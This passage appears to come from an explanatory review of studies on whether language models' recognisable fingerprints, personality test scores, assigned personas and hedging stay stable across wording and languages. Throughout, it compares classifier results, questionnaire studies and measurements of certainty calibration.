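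Length and formatting cannot be the whole explanation. When Sun and colleagues told the four smaller models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 per cent, and when they asked for plain text it fell to 91.4. Summaries of the chat models' replies also suggest that content helps identify a model. The summaries drop most of the detail and were all supposed to be a single paragraph, yet the classifier identified the right model nearly three times as often as it would have by guessing.

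Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on how much freedom the task gave the models. They trained a classifier on other questions and tested it on five kinds of task. It was right 95.3 per cent of the time on arguments and advice, 87.8 on creative writing and 84.7 on explanations. Accuracy fell to 39.4 per cent when the models had to combine four supplied notes, and to 35.9 when they had to rewrite a supplied passage. A supplied passage influences the wording of the rewrite but still leaves many of the words open, whereas it mostly fixes the content. So a good part of the fingerprint probably lies in the choice of content, or in the structure that goes with it.

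The high score for advice may reflect character, since caution and encouragement should show most clearly there. But advice also leaves the most room for other differences, such as how many options a reply lists and whether it ends with a recommendation.

Meaning is hard to measure separately from wording. Researchers often use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Using embeddings alone, Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified 66.0 per cent of the original replies but only 50.9 per cent of the stripped ones, although stripping should change the meaning very little. The team warns that embeddings also carry traces of vocabulary, style and structure.

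Sun and colleagues also showed four model judges 35 pairs of replies, without saying which model had written which, and asked each judge to describe how the two models' replies differed. All four described GPT-4o as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude as brief and plain. Their descriptions of tone, which is closer to personality, agreed much less. Grok called GPT-4o warm and inviting, while Claude called it authoritative and formal. Gemini described Claude as informal and conversational, but Claude described its own replies as analytical and cautious.

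Recognising a model is therefore different from knowing its character. A teacher may recognise a pupil's essays by their length and frequent lists without learning whether the pupil is generous. High accuracy also doesn't mean that two models are very different, since a classifier can use any consistent difference, however small. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's replies and then tested it on them, it attributed 82.8 per cent to ChatGPT, but a classifier trained on both models told them apart 97.7 per cent of the time.

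### Fingerprints without character training

Base models provide a more direct test, because nobody has trained them to play an assistant. Sun and colleagues had the base versions of the four smaller models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) continue passages from web pages. The table compares the base versions with the post-trained ones. Guessing among the four models would be right 25 per cent of the time.

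| Text given to the classifier | Base models (%) | Post-trained models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3 | 96.3 |
| Paraphrase | 71.7 | 92.2 |
| Chinese translation | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| One-paragraph summary | 44.7 | 57.5 |

A classifier could recognise a base model from its text translated into Chinese about three times in four. A model therefore does not need character training to be recognisable, even after translation.

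The post-trained models were easier to recognise than the base models, and translation lowered their recognition rate by only 3.6 points, compared with 13.3 for the base models. This difference may not come from a character added by post-training, because the base models continued web pages while the post-trained models answered questions. The post-trained models also always chose the most probable next token, while the base models picked with some randomness, which makes their text less regular. Post-training also teaches habits of layout and length as well as character. Formatting alone identified the post-trained models 77.7 per cent of the time, but the base models only 38.5 per cent.

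Much of a base model's fingerprint seems to come from its training text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on the output of six public base models of similar size. It identified the correct model 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Some of the distinguishing features were leftovers from web pages, such as the word "Tags". One model tended to produce "XXXX", which often replaces a removed phone number or e-mail address. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) links fingerprints to training data more directly. Its classifier learned to distinguish several large collections of web text, and could then often identify which collection a model had been trained on from the model's output.

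Models trained on identical text can still be told apart. Suzuki and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens and varied one thing at a time. In each comparison below, the classifier chose between three models, so guessing would give 33.3 per cent accuracy.

| What differed between the models | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Size | 55.6 |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the training texts) | 46.1 |
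| Initial weights only | 39.9 |
| Order of the texts in a short later round of instruction training | 40.3 |

The random seed is a number that settles the arbitrary choices in a training run. Developers attach no importance to it, yet it slightly changes the text the model writes. A classifier that only counted words and word fragments did almost as well, at 44.5 per cent, so the differences are mainly in word frequency. They also faded with longer training, up to a trillion tokens.

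*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that preferences for particular tokens, set by the random seed before training, can be detected at any later stage. This is compatible with the fading that Suzuki and colleagues observed, because the newer method uses the network's numerical outputs directly, and a preference may be measurable there long after it stops having much effect on the text.

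These accidents of training explain only a little of what makes the commercial chatbots recognisable, since the classifier's accuracy was 13 points above guessing, compared with Sun's 77. But they show that a classifier can recognise a model by properties that nobody would call personality.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Sun's translations test only finished replies. To test whether the models themselves are recognisable across languages, researchers need to train a classifier on replies the models wrote in English, for example, and test it on replies they wrote in Chinese.

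La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, tested how well classifiers could identify who or what wrote news articles in 18 languages. Journalists wrote some of the articles, and seven older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, wrote the rest. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses a model's texts or credits it with someone else's. Guessing would score 0.125. The best classifier scored 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages. When classifiers were trained on a single language, the best average score across all 18 was 0.43 for training in English, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.68 for Russian. The best score for a classifier trained on English articles and tested on Chinese ones was 0.25.

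Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, had five recent models write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. With the larger of their two training sets, Russian was the worst language to train on, with an average F1 score of 0.410 on the other languages, and Italian was the best, at 0.894. This casts doubt on La Cava and colleagues' suggestion that Russian works well because its many word endings push the classifier towards deeper patterns.

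A classifier trained on Italian books scored 0.981 on Spanish ones. Chinese was the hardest language to transfer to, with an average score of 0.582. Methods based on sequences of words and characters scored close to zero in most language pairs, as one would expect if they had learned the vocabulary of a single language. These scores could fall below chance because the classifiers could decline to name a model when unsure.

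But the models had not all written about the same subjects. In the books used for training, DeepSeek wrote only literature and fiction, while one of the Gemini models wrote about history, biography and the arts. A classifier could therefore do well in Spanish partly by recognising fiction. The classifier trained on Italian seems to have done this, because a change of genre hurt it more than a change of language. It scored 0.981 on Spanish books in the familiar genres, but only 0.676 on Italian books in genres that were new for each model.

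The older study, by La Cava and colleagues, had a similar problem. One of its classifiers trained on all 18 languages scored 0.90 on news but 0.24 on social media posts, and no other classifier did better on the posts. So a failure to recognise a model in a new language may be due as much to the classifier as to the model.

Modarres and colleagues ran the best controlled of these tests. All eight models answered the same questions, so a classifier could not identify a model by its subject matter. GPT-4o mini translated the English questions into Persian and Chinese, and the models replied in those languages. A classifier trained and tested in the same language was right 81 to 86 per cent of the time. The table shows its accuracy when the training and test languages differed. Guessing would again be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

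| Training language → test language | Ordinary classifier (%) | After subtracting the average reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English → Persian | 34.8 | 44.8 |
| English → Chinese | 39.0 | 59.1 |
| Persian → English | 19.7 | 48.0 |
| Persian → Chinese | 34.8 | 55.8 |
| Chinese → English | 36.4 | 59.5 |
| Chinese → Persian | 35.5 | 51.1 |
| Average | 33.4 | 53.0 |

For the right-hand column, the researchers computed an embedding for each reply and subtracted the average of all eight models' embeddings for the same question. If every model tells the bakery owner to check the sales forecast, the subtraction removes that shared advice and leaves how each reply differs from the rest. It probably also removes much of the effect of the language, since all eight replies are in the same language, whether Persian or Chinese. The gain of about 20 points therefore suggests that the ordinary classifier missed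 similarities that were already present. But the method needs all eight replies to every question, so it can't identify a single text of unknown origin.

Paraphrasing the replies made little difference to this transfer. The ordinary classifier's average went from 33.4 to 33.9 per cent, and the average after subtraction went from 53.0 to 50.2. Removing the formatting, punctuation and opening and closing words had a much larger effect, lowering the averages to 24.1 and 39.0. A classifier using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition averaged 29.7 per cent across languages, close to the 30.6 per cent for one using embeddings without the subtraction. A good deal of what stays recognisable in a model's replies from English to Persian is therefore their layout.

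After both paraphrasing and stripping, the classifier's average accuracy was still 23.1 and 36.6 per cent. The translated questions may account for some of this, if their English phrasing drew similar replies from a model in each language. The rest could come from a stable disposition, such as being more ready than other models to warn people about risks. It could equally come from a habit of offering seven suggestions where other models offer five, and the classifier's accuracy would be the same in either case.

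## Do personality scores and assigned personas survive a change of wording or language?

A classifier can recognise a model without showing which trait, if any, it has detected. Personality questionnaires measure traits that are named in advance, so researchers have given language models the tests that psychologists give to people, and varied the wording or language of the questions to see whether the scores change.

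### Giving a model a personality test

Most of these tests measure the Big Five: openness (roughly, curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). The Big Five Inventory, a common version, has 44 short statements, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot", which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements count in reverse, so agreeing with "Tends to be quiet" lowers the extraversion score. The older Eysenck questionnaires measure extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (closer to tough-mindedness than to mental illness). They also include a lie scale, meant to detect people who claim to be implausibly virtuous.

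Researchers usually test a model by putting one statement into a prompt and asking for a number. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation and had to reply with a single digit. A digit has no tone or phrasing, so the question is the only part of such a test whose wording can vary.

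However, the test records only what the model reports about itself. A model might give itself a 5 for "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and still answer the bakery owner curtly. People filling in a questionnaire can remember how they have behaved, whereas a model may be repeating how people describe AI assistants or giving the kind of answer that its trainers rewarded. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports a discrepancy between models' assessments of their own personality and the decisions they make. But Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which models' self-reports correlated with their behaviour, along with one that challenges the use of human personality tests on models at all.

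### Reordering and paraphrasing the questions

PERSIST, a project by Tosato and colleagues, tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and collected more than two million responses. It used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness.

The researchers gave the models the 71 statements one at a time, in 250 random orders, and normally kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. In a separate experiment, they had another model write 100 paraphrases of each statement, which two of the researchers checked and improved. They mostly set the models to choose the most probable answer every time, so the variation between runs came from the changes to the test rather than from chance.

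Changing the order alone changed the scores. Even the models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale, which the researchers consider substantial. A model that answered a question with 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The figure could therefore describe a model whose answers vary slightly on every question, or one that answers most questions the same way every time and varies widely on a few. Most of the experiments included only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B.

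Question order matters only because earlier answers stay in the conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, reordering made no difference. They therefore partly measured how a model's earlier ratings influence its later ones.

Larger models gave steadier answers and rated themselves more favorably. They scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits, often outside the usual human range. This may explain some of the steadiness, as Tosato and colleagues point out, since a model that gives itself a 5 for every admirable quality has little room to vary.

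In the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added no significant variation beyond what reordering caused. It did add some in the four larger models. Keeping the conversation history made the smaller models much less consistent and the larger ones more consistent, perhaps because a more capable model can use its earlier answers as a guide. Four models are too few to tell at what size these effects change.

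Asking models to reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, even though many models became more certain of each answer. According to the researchers, the models produced different justifications in different runs, which led them to different ratings. Word choice in these runs was partly random, and a long chain of reasoning gives that randomness more opportunities to affect the result.

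The models' answers varied about as much after the team rewrote the statements about human experience, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The team was testing whether the answers varied because the original statements made no sense for a model.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. That conclusion is much broader than their evidence, which consists of single-digit answers. A model could alternate between 4 and 5 for "Is a reliable worker" and still warn every bakery owner about the lease. But the study gives a useful baseline for research on languages. If a model's agreeableness score differs by 0.2 points between English and Turkish, the difference means little unless it is larger than the one produced by shuffling the English questions.

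### Personality tests in several languages

Jacopo Amidei and three colleagues at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya gave GPT-4o a short Eysenck questionnaire in English, Hebrew, Brazilian Portuguese, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. The university's *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes* reports that the scores varied significantly with the language.

The researchers used Google Translate, so the translations might have caused the differences. In a further test without translation, they asked GPT-4o in English to answer as a native speaker from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or Ireland. The scores still differed, in ways that matched national stereotypes. The team concluded that the differences between languages came partly from cultural associations with each language or country, not only from translation.

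The test with English speakers shows that GPT-4o can reproduce national stereotypes when asked. It doesn't show that a question in Turkish triggers a Turkish stereotype when no one asks for one, because assigning a nationality and changing the language are different interventions, as Won and Hu found for interpersonal advice. Translating the Turkish questionnaire back into English would be a more direct control. If GPT-4o's scores on this version matched those on the original, the translation would probably have changed little. Using several independent translations would also help, and Amidei's team recommends comparing translation systems. The team also warns that the scores are not exact measures and can't be compared directly with human results. GPT-4o answered consistently enough on extraversion and neuroticism, but less so on psychoticism.

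A different problem is that rating scales let a model agree with every flattering statement. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared a seven-point rating scale with a forced-choice test, in which the model ranks three statements by how well they describe it. The statements concern different traits but are about equally flattering, so ranking one above another doesn't make the model look better. To invent an example, one statement might be about keeping promises, another about making friends easily and the third about enjoying art.

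Some of the models' ratings contradicted each other. Li and colleagues compared each model's ratings of straightforward statements with its ratings of reversed ones, which should agree once the reversed ratings are flipped. Llama 3.1 8B had a consistency index of 0.333, or an average gap of 4.7 points out of a possible 6. A model that agreed with nearly everything, including statements that contradict each other, would get a result like this. GPT-4o had an index of 0.733, or an average gap of 1.9 points.

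On the forced-choice test, the six models' consistency ranged from 0.784 to 0.928. Consistency here means how often a model ranks two statements the same way when the three statements in a group appear in a different order. By its formula the index cannot fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66. Because this measure differs from the earlier one, the higher scores can't show which format is more reliable. GPT-4o, at 0.923, nearly always kept the same ranking, so its answers depended little on the order of the statements within each group.

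Li and colleagues then gave the forced-choice test to four of the models in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish and Arabic. Personality scores changed least across languages for GPT-4o and most for GPT-3.5, the oldest model. Excluding GPT-3.5, the models tended to score lower on neuroticism in Chinese and on extraversion in Spanish. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical profiles in Chinese, which the researchers take as a sign that models learn cultural characteristics from text in that language.

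The translation could be a simpler explanation. All the models answered the same Chinese questionnaire, so if a translator had made the statements about anxiety sound harsher than in English, every model might have ranked them lower. The translations came from an open-source project, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated them rigorously. A faulty translation would produce the same agreement between models, so that agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their questions came from different sources. The scores are also partly relative. A model that ranks the statement about making friends last has to rank the other two higher, so a low extraversion score can reflect a strong preference for another statement.

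### Scoring conversations instead of self-reports

The alternative is to let the model talk and have someone else judge its personality. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 converse with a second AI agent in English and Japanese. They varied three parts of its instructions: personality (high in one of the Big Five traits, or no instruction), role (chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer), and expressive style (as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or no particular style). They ran 20 conversations for each of the 54 combinations, or 1,080 in each language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the personality that GPT-5.2 showed on a five-point scale.

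The differences between English and Japanese were mostly small. To check the judge, the researchers had a second model, o3-mini, also score the English conversations. The table compares the typical difference between languages with the typical difference between judges, both measured as root-mean-square differences in average scores, which give extra weight to large discrepancies.

| Trait | English and Japanese conversations, same judge | Same English conversations, two judges |
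|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

For every trait except neuroticism, changing the judge moved the scores at least as much as changing the language. Some of the gap between judges may come from one being consistently stricter, which wouldn't affect a comparison between languages that uses a single judge. But a judge can also be stricter in one language than in another, and Gemini's instructions were in English for both languages. So GPT-5.2's manner could really differ between English and Japanese, but these scores give little reason to think the difference is large.

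The differences were concentrated in a few combinations. When GPT-5.2 chatted emotionally without an assigned personality, it seemed much more neurotic in English than in Japanese. When it played an anxious salesperson with a rational style, it seemed calmer in Japanese. Averaging over all the conversations would hide both results. The differences could come from how GPT-5.2 expresses emotion in Japanese or from how Gemini interprets it. It is hard to say which without translated conversations to compare.

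The style instructions had a much larger effect than the language. In the English conversations, whether GPT-5.2 was told to be emotional or rational accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in conscientiousness and 40 per cent in agreeableness. Telling it to be conscientious or agreeable accounted for only 7 and 12 per cent, respectively. A rational style made it seem more conscientious and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable, even when the instructions mentioned neither trait. For neuroticism, however, the instruction to be anxious and tense accounted for 68 per cent of the variation and the style for only 5 per cent.

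This suggests that a judge's impression of kindness or diligence depends heavily on manner. GPT-5.2 may also be so agreeable by default that telling it to be kind changes little. Style instructions can change content as well as wording. A salesperson trying to be as rational as possible will probably talk more about the microwave's features and less about the joy of a hot dinner, which changes what the customer learns.

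### A nationality that changes with the language

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) introduces its study with the example of a British user who asks a chatbot to name a great writer. The chatbot names Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, although the user's nationality is clear in both conversations. The experiments differed from this example because they gave the nationality to the model instead of the user, with instructions such as "You are a person from Mexico", and Britain was not among the eight countries tested.

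The researchers took 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?", and removed the name of the country. Each answer option corresponded to a particular country. They tested three fairly small models from 2024 on these questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian, both with and without assigning the models a nationality.

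Their measure of consistency starts from the share of language pairs that give the same answer. If a model chooses football in six languages and baseball in two, then 16 of the 28 possible pairs agree, or 57 per cent. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a model that always chose option A would agree with itself perfectly without having understood anything. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

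κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model uses four options equally often overall, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and the example gives (0.57 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect consistency. Models sometimes give an answer that isn't one of the options. Leaving out these replies would make a model look more consistent than it was, so Resck and colleagues count each one as a unique answer that matches no other. They call this version Singleton Fleiss's κ.

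They also tried to remove the inconsistency with a training method called C-3PO. For each training question, they collect the model's answers in all eight languages without assigning a nationality. The most common answer becomes the target if at least two languages agree on it and there is no tie, so no person has to decide which answer is right. Training then makes the target more probable in every language and a competing answer less probable. If the model's original answer in a language differed from the target, that answer is the competing one for that language.

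The table shows the consistency scores before and after this training. The rows with a nationality are averages over the eight nationalities.

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.581 |
| Original model, given a nationality | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.618 |
| After C-3PO training | 0.405 | 0.484 | 0.658 |
| After C-3PO training, given a nationality | 0.409 | 0.473 | 0.664 |

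Telling a model which country it came from raised consistency by only 0.015 to 0.037, while the training raised it by 0.07 to 0.10. The country should have settled most of these questions, since a Mexican should have the same favourite sport whether the question is in Greek or Korean. The training also helped when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

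A model that gave the American answer in every language while playing a Mexican would score a perfect 1 for consistency without staying in character. Resck and colleagues therefore measured how often the answers fitted the assigned nationality. After the training, this share went from 42 to 43 per cent for Qwen, from 50 to 43 per cent for Llama and from 58 to 56 per cent for Gemma. The training made the models' answers more uniform across languages but did not make them fit the persona better, and Llama's fit became noticeably worse. This is not surprising, because the training target was whatever most languages agreed on when the model had no assigned nationality. A modified version of the method recovered most of Llama's loss.

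The researchers recommend such training only when an explicit persona determines which culture the answers should reflect. If a user hasn't said where they live, naming Cervantes when answering in Spanish may be a sensible guess.

All three models were less consistent across the five languages with less text online than across English, Chinese and Spanish. Qwen's consistency scores were 0.271 and 0.461, respectively. Resck and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the shortage of text, because the languages also differ in script, region and translation quality.

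These results fit poorly with the idea that content persists across languages better than manner does. The content changed here, whereas Nagao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made a mostly similar impression in English and Japanese conversations. But nationality is an unusual persona, because the language itself suggests where someone comes from and can conflict with the assigned nationality. Writing in Greek would not conflict with an instruction to be cautious in the same way. The three models in the nationality study were also much smaller and older than GPT-5.2, and consistency rose with size among them.

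### Do bilingual people have two personalities?

People's scores can shift with language too. In *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006) tested three groups of Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States and Mexico, a total of 225 people according to Scientific American. Participants completed the Big Five Inventory once in each language and scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English. English-speaking Americans also scored higher on these traits than Spanish-speaking Mexicans, so the bilinguals' scores moved towards those of typical speakers of the language they were using. According to a British Psychological Society summary, the researchers checked the translations and found that they did not explain the effect. Ramírez-Esparza described the changes as modest.

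They favoured an explanation called cultural frame switching, in which a cue such as language leads people who have absorbed two cultures to see the world through one of them. But the lower agreeableness scores in Spanish were puzzling, because Mexican culture places a high value on *simpatía*, a warm and respectful way of dealing with others that avoids conflict. Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hablo Inglés y Español* that the original team suspected *simpatía* also calls for modesty. Someone reading the questions in Spanish may feel that claiming great kindness is boastful, and so give themselves a lower rating.

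Instead of using rating scales, Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues asked 193 Mexican-American bilinguals to describe their personality for 15 minutes in each language, about a week apart. A program then found words that tended to occur together. In general, the English descriptions reflected American themes more, and the Spanish ones reflected Mexican themes more. The researchers named the themes themselves, which leaves room for interpretation, but one student clearly chose different facts about herself in each language, as well as different words. She wrote in English about her love of learning and good grades, and in Spanish about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend.

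Not every study finds a shift. *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?* reports no significant difference on any trait for 39 people in Hong Kong who took the Big Five Inventory in Chinese and then, about 18 months later, in English. The group was small, and its members were not fully bilingual, so they may have lacked the second cultural frame that the explanation requires.

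A change in a model's scores between languages doesn't by itself show that its character consists of wording habits. Few of us would say that the bilingual student has no stable character because she described herself differently in Spanish. Modesty could also make a questionnaire misleading. If modest people rate themselves lower in Spanish, a model that learned from their writing might do the same without being any less kind to a Spanish-speaking baker.

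The comparison with bilingual people doesn't explain why models change. A bilingual person remembers the same life in both languages, whereas a model learned Spanish from many people, most of whom had no connection to those who wrote its English text. Learning to predict Spanish text well would tend to move the model towards the typical Spanish speaker, whether or not it had a persistent underlying character.

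People's Big Five scores also stay fairly stable over time within a single language, so a shift between English and Spanish stands out. The models in PERSIST, by contrast, changed their ratings when the same English questions came in a different order. Psychologists have also spent decades checking what these questionnaires measure in people, while Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the tests lack formal validation for models. A difference between a model's English and Spanish scores would be more informative if it predicted the model's behavior. For instance, if GPT-4o rated itself as less agreeable in Spanish, one could check whether it also gave Spanish-speaking bakers harsher feedback on the same plan.

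## Does a model hedge the same way in every language?

Hedging can differ in frequency, strength and calibration, and counting the hedges in a reply measures only frequency. Frequency is how often a model writes phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Strength is how doubtful those phrases sound to a native reader. Calibration here is whether the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. A model could hedge equally often in English and Korean but sound more doubtful, or give more useful warnings, in one of them.

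A count of hedges measures only how often a model hedges, and even that is hard to compare between languages. To say "The bakery is probably closed", a Spanish speaker can write "La panadería estará cerrada", using the future tense to mark a guess. A Japanese speaker might write "Panya wa shimatte iru to omoimasu", which ends with the equivalent of "I think". A program that searches for words like "probably" would find the English hedge but miss the Spanish one. It could find the Japanese hedge, but Japanese speakers use such phrases so routinely that a reader may hardly notice it.

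Some softening expresses politeness rather than doubt, as when a seller who is sure of the price politely turns down an offer. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, a 2026 study of AI agents bargaining, the agents softened their rejections and counter-offers more often in Korean than in English. The sellers also conceded more in Korean, so the softer wording came with a change in behavior.

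### Strong wording and wrong answers

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) is the most direct comparison of hedging across languages. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely express confidence in words unless asked, so the researchers began each prompt with ten sample answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing uncertainty. They chose these expressions from phrases that paid participants had suggested in each language.

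Three people per language then rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7 for how certain they sounded. The researchers called ratings of 1 or 2 weak, 3 to 5 moderate, and 6 or 7 strong.

GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the habits that linguists had described for each language. In Japanese, 59 per cent of its phrases were weak, compared with about 4 per cent in English. Strong phrases made up 42 per cent in English, 53 per cent in German and 80 per cent in Mandarin. The prompts contained the same mix of certainty and uncertainty in every language, so the mix can't explain these differences. The phrases in the prompts might explain some of them, if the Japanese volunteers had suggested weaker ones for the model to copy.

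Like model judges, the human raters may have applied different standards in different languages. Rathi and colleagues cite agreement between raters of the same language, which can't rule this out, but they reduced the risk by choosing raters whose judgements matched their own on a trial set.

To measure calibration, Rathi and colleagues calculated an overconfidence rate, the percentage of strongly worded answers that were wrong. The table compares GPT-4o's overconfidence rate with its error rate on all the questions, and shows how often readers in a separate experiment relied on strongly worded answers.

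| Language | All answers: wrong (%) | Strongly worded answers: wrong (%) | Readers relied on strong wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0 | 11.3 | 66.3 |
| French | 23.7 | 16.0 | 54.5 |
| German | 22.2 | 15.4 | 61.9 |
| Japanese | 22.9 | 14.9 | 78.9 |
| Mandarin | 24.3 | 18 | not tested |

The overconfidence rate was lowest in English, but so was the error rate. In all five languages, strongly worded answers were wrong about 6 to 8 percentage points less often than answers overall. By this rough comparison, GPT-4o's strong wording was about equally informative in each language, although it used strong wording nearly twice as often in Mandarin as in English.

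Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, shows why the overconfidence rate needs this comparison. In German, 77 per cent of its strongly worded answers were wrong, but so were 77 per cent of all its answers, about what guessing among four options would produce. The two rates were also within three points of each other in English, French and Japanese. The model's overconfidence rate was therefore higher outside English almost entirely because it made more mistakes, and its strong wording was almost no guide to whether an answer was right in any of these languages.

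### How a well-adapted hedge can mislead

For the reader experiment, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". For each one, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak phrases in it.

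Participants relied on weak, moderate and strong phrases more often in Japanese than in English. The same people read both languages, so a general difference between Japanese and English speakers can't explain this. More likely, they treated Japanese hedges as a normal way of talking.

Multiplying the reliance rate by the overconfidence rate estimates how often a reader would accept a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 11.7 per cent in Japanese and 7.5 per cent in English. It doesn't measure a Japanese reader's overall risk, because most of GPT-4o's Japanese answers were weakly worded. It also combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions. Still, it doesn't support the assumption that more hedging makes Japanese readers safer.

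A model can follow a language's norms for hedging and still mislead people. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time in both English and Japanese, but hedges 10 per cent of its English answers and 60 per cent of its Japanese ones, as a Japanese writer might. If it hedges right and wrong Japanese answers at the same rate, its hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80 per cent of the time. Every reply sounds natural, but the hedges don't help a reader spot the wrong ones, and adding more wouldn't change that.

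Hedges are poorly calibrated even when models produce them spontaneously in English. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions without asking them to express confidence. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Suppose we took one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guessed that the more tentative one was wrong, tossing a coin to break ties. We would be correct 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

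Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from each question, so that one about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3 per cent of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the models responded to missing information mainly by asking for it, and hardly at all by hedging their guesses.

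Such a request is part of a reply's content, so a competent translation should preserve it. An "I think" is much easier to lose.

### What translation does to hedges

Many studies translate replies into English before scoring them, which is a particular problem when measuring hedging. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 round-trip translations. It used 17 set-ups with different translation models, intermediate languages and chain structures.

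Hedges became less common. Evidential markers, which show where a claim comes from ("according to police"), became more common, as did factive markers, which present a claim as established ("officials know that"). A tentative claim could therefore read as more certain by the end. The articles also became more formal, with fewer verbs in the active voice and more abstract nouns. For example, "the owner closed the shop" might become "the closure of the shop".

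These were news articles, not a model's own replies. Reporters often attribute claims to other people, while a chatbot giving advice is more likely to write "I think" or "I'd wait". Translation may affect those phrases differently from attributions. Twelve round trips are also far more than a typical study uses.

The size of the shift is clearer for paraphrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase English sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did. The paraphrases changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24 to 38 per cent of the radiology sentences.

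Across paraphrasing and other rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology reports. One report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. The changes could also accumulate over repeated paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five.

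Better instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51 to 40 per cent on average. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so an average over many paraphrases might look accurate even though many individual ones had altered the certainty.

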